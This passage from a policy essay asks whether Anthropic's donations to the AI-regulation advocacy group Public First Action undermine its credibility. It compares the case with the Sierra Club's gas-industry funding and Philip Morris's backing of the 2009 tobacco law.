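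Most people also want regulation and outside checks. In another Gallup survey from 2025, conducted for the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts, far more than chose the companies.

None of these polls asked about Anthropic by name, or about safety groups that take money from AI labs, so they can't show whether people see Anthropic as an exception to their distrust, or whether they would trust Public First Action less after learning that Anthropic donated to it. Even a poll showing that people like Anthropic wouldn't settle the second question, since someone may admire a company's products and still object to it funding political groups.

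Researchers could test how funding affects trust by showing people the same Public First ad and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would be told nothing about the ad's funding, the second that Anthropic had given the network $40 million, and the third that Anthropic had given the money on condition that none of it go to elections. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the restriction reassures people. If about half of viewers trusted the ad without funding information, each group would need roughly 1,570 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. The study would cost very little compared with either network's advertising.

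Distrust may matter less when a group argues for regulation in general than when it argues for specific rules. According to Transformer, Carson has argued that his group needs less money than Leading the Future because the public already agrees with him. Anthropic described its July gift as a way to "raise the salience" of AI policy. If viewers already want regulation, an ad doesn't need much credibility to make them think about the issue more.

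Voters have no settled opinion on whether a law should cover models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or on who should be able to block a release. Legislators have to rely on experts and advocates for such details, and are more likely than voters to know who funds these sources. A reputation for serving Anthropic therefore probably hurts an advocacy group most in congressional offices, where the experiments on television ads are least informative.

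### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the gas company Chesapeake Energy, and people connected with the company. The money helped pay for Beyond Coal, a campaign to close coal-fired power plants and stop new ones. Gas was coal's main competitor for generating electricity, so McClendon had a commercial reason to help.

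The Sierra Club kept its donations from the gas industry secret. While the club was receiving them, its executive director, Carl Pope, publicly promoted gas as a cleaner alternative to coal, and some of its local volunteers were fighting gas drilling near their homes. Michael Brune, who succeeded Pope in 2010, ended the donations that year and turned down about $30 million more. Time magazine revealed the donations in February 2012. Brune then wrote that advocates shouldn't take money from industries they are trying to change, and the club started a campaign against natural gas.

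The revelation angered members and gave critics a reason to doubt what the club had said about gas, but the coal campaign survived, and large donors, at least, still thought it was worth funding. Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave it $50 million in 2011, before the story broke, and another $30 million in 2015, after the gas money was widely known.

The money may not have changed the club's position on gas. Many environmentalists at the time thought gas was better than coal, and the club's turn against it also followed a change of leadership and new evidence about the harms of drilling. But once the secret funding became public, the club couldn't easily prove that it had reached its earlier position independently, so it looked less independent whether or not the money had influenced it.

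Public First Action has a similar problem because its donor, Anthropic, sells a product that the group wants to regulate, and some of the policies they both support would hurt Anthropic's competitors. The group also has to decide whether to criticize Anthropic, as the Sierra Club had to decide whether to criticize gas drilling.

Anthropic's gifts differ from McClendon's gifts to the Sierra Club in two important ways. McClendon paid for a campaign against coal that included no demands on gas companies, while Anthropic is funding a campaign for rules that would also bind Anthropic. Anthropic also announced its gifts itself, so a reporter can't reveal its $40 million the way Time revealed the gas money. But if a chip company or an investor with a large stake in the rules turned out to be among Public First Action's unnamed donors, the case would be much more like the Sierra Club's.

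### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it began supporting federal regulation of tobacco in the early 2000s. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) concluded from internal documents that the company wanted to repair its public image, regain legitimacy and improve its position in lawsuits.

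President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on June 22, 2009, after it passed the Senate 79 to 17. The law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, review new products before they went on sale and limit advertising, though the agency could not ban cigarettes. Tobacco companies had to fund this regulation through fees proportional to their market share. The fees rose from $85 million in 2009 to $712 million a year by 2019.

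R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, two of Philip Morris's competitors, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." They had a point that advertising limits help the leading brand, because smokers are less likely to switch when nobody can advertise freely. But Philip Morris also had to pay the largest part of the fees because it had the largest market share. Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory describes the alliance between Philip Morris and the health groups well, with the health groups as the Baptists.

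Philip Morris's bad reputation didn't stop the tobacco regulation bill it supported. Most large public health groups also backed the bill, although some tobacco control researchers, including Michael Siegel of Boston University, thought it gave the company too much. Philip Morris's support may have helped by dividing the industry's opposition. Legislators could vote for regulation without believing the company had become responsible.

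Philip Morris also opposed some uses of the law it had supported. It stayed out when R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the advertising limits in 2009, but joined them in 2015 in suing the FDA over rules for changes to cigarette labels. Its parent company, Altria, later opposed the agency's plan to ban menthol cigarettes. A company's position on a bill is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once a regulator starts making decisions that cost it money.

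Like Philip Morris, Anthropic is a large company that supports regulation of its own industry while opponents say the rules would protect its market position. But in 2006, a federal court found that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Anthropic has no comparable record, and it publicly warns about the dangers of its products. Outsiders have more trouble checking whether those warnings are accurate, because much of the concern about AI involves misuse and future systems, whereas cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended.

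The companies also treated advocacy groups differently. Philip Morris lobbied under its own name. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the health group most involved in negotiating the bill with the company, took no tobacco money. People who distrusted Philip Morris could accuse the health group of making a bad deal, but not of taking the company's money.
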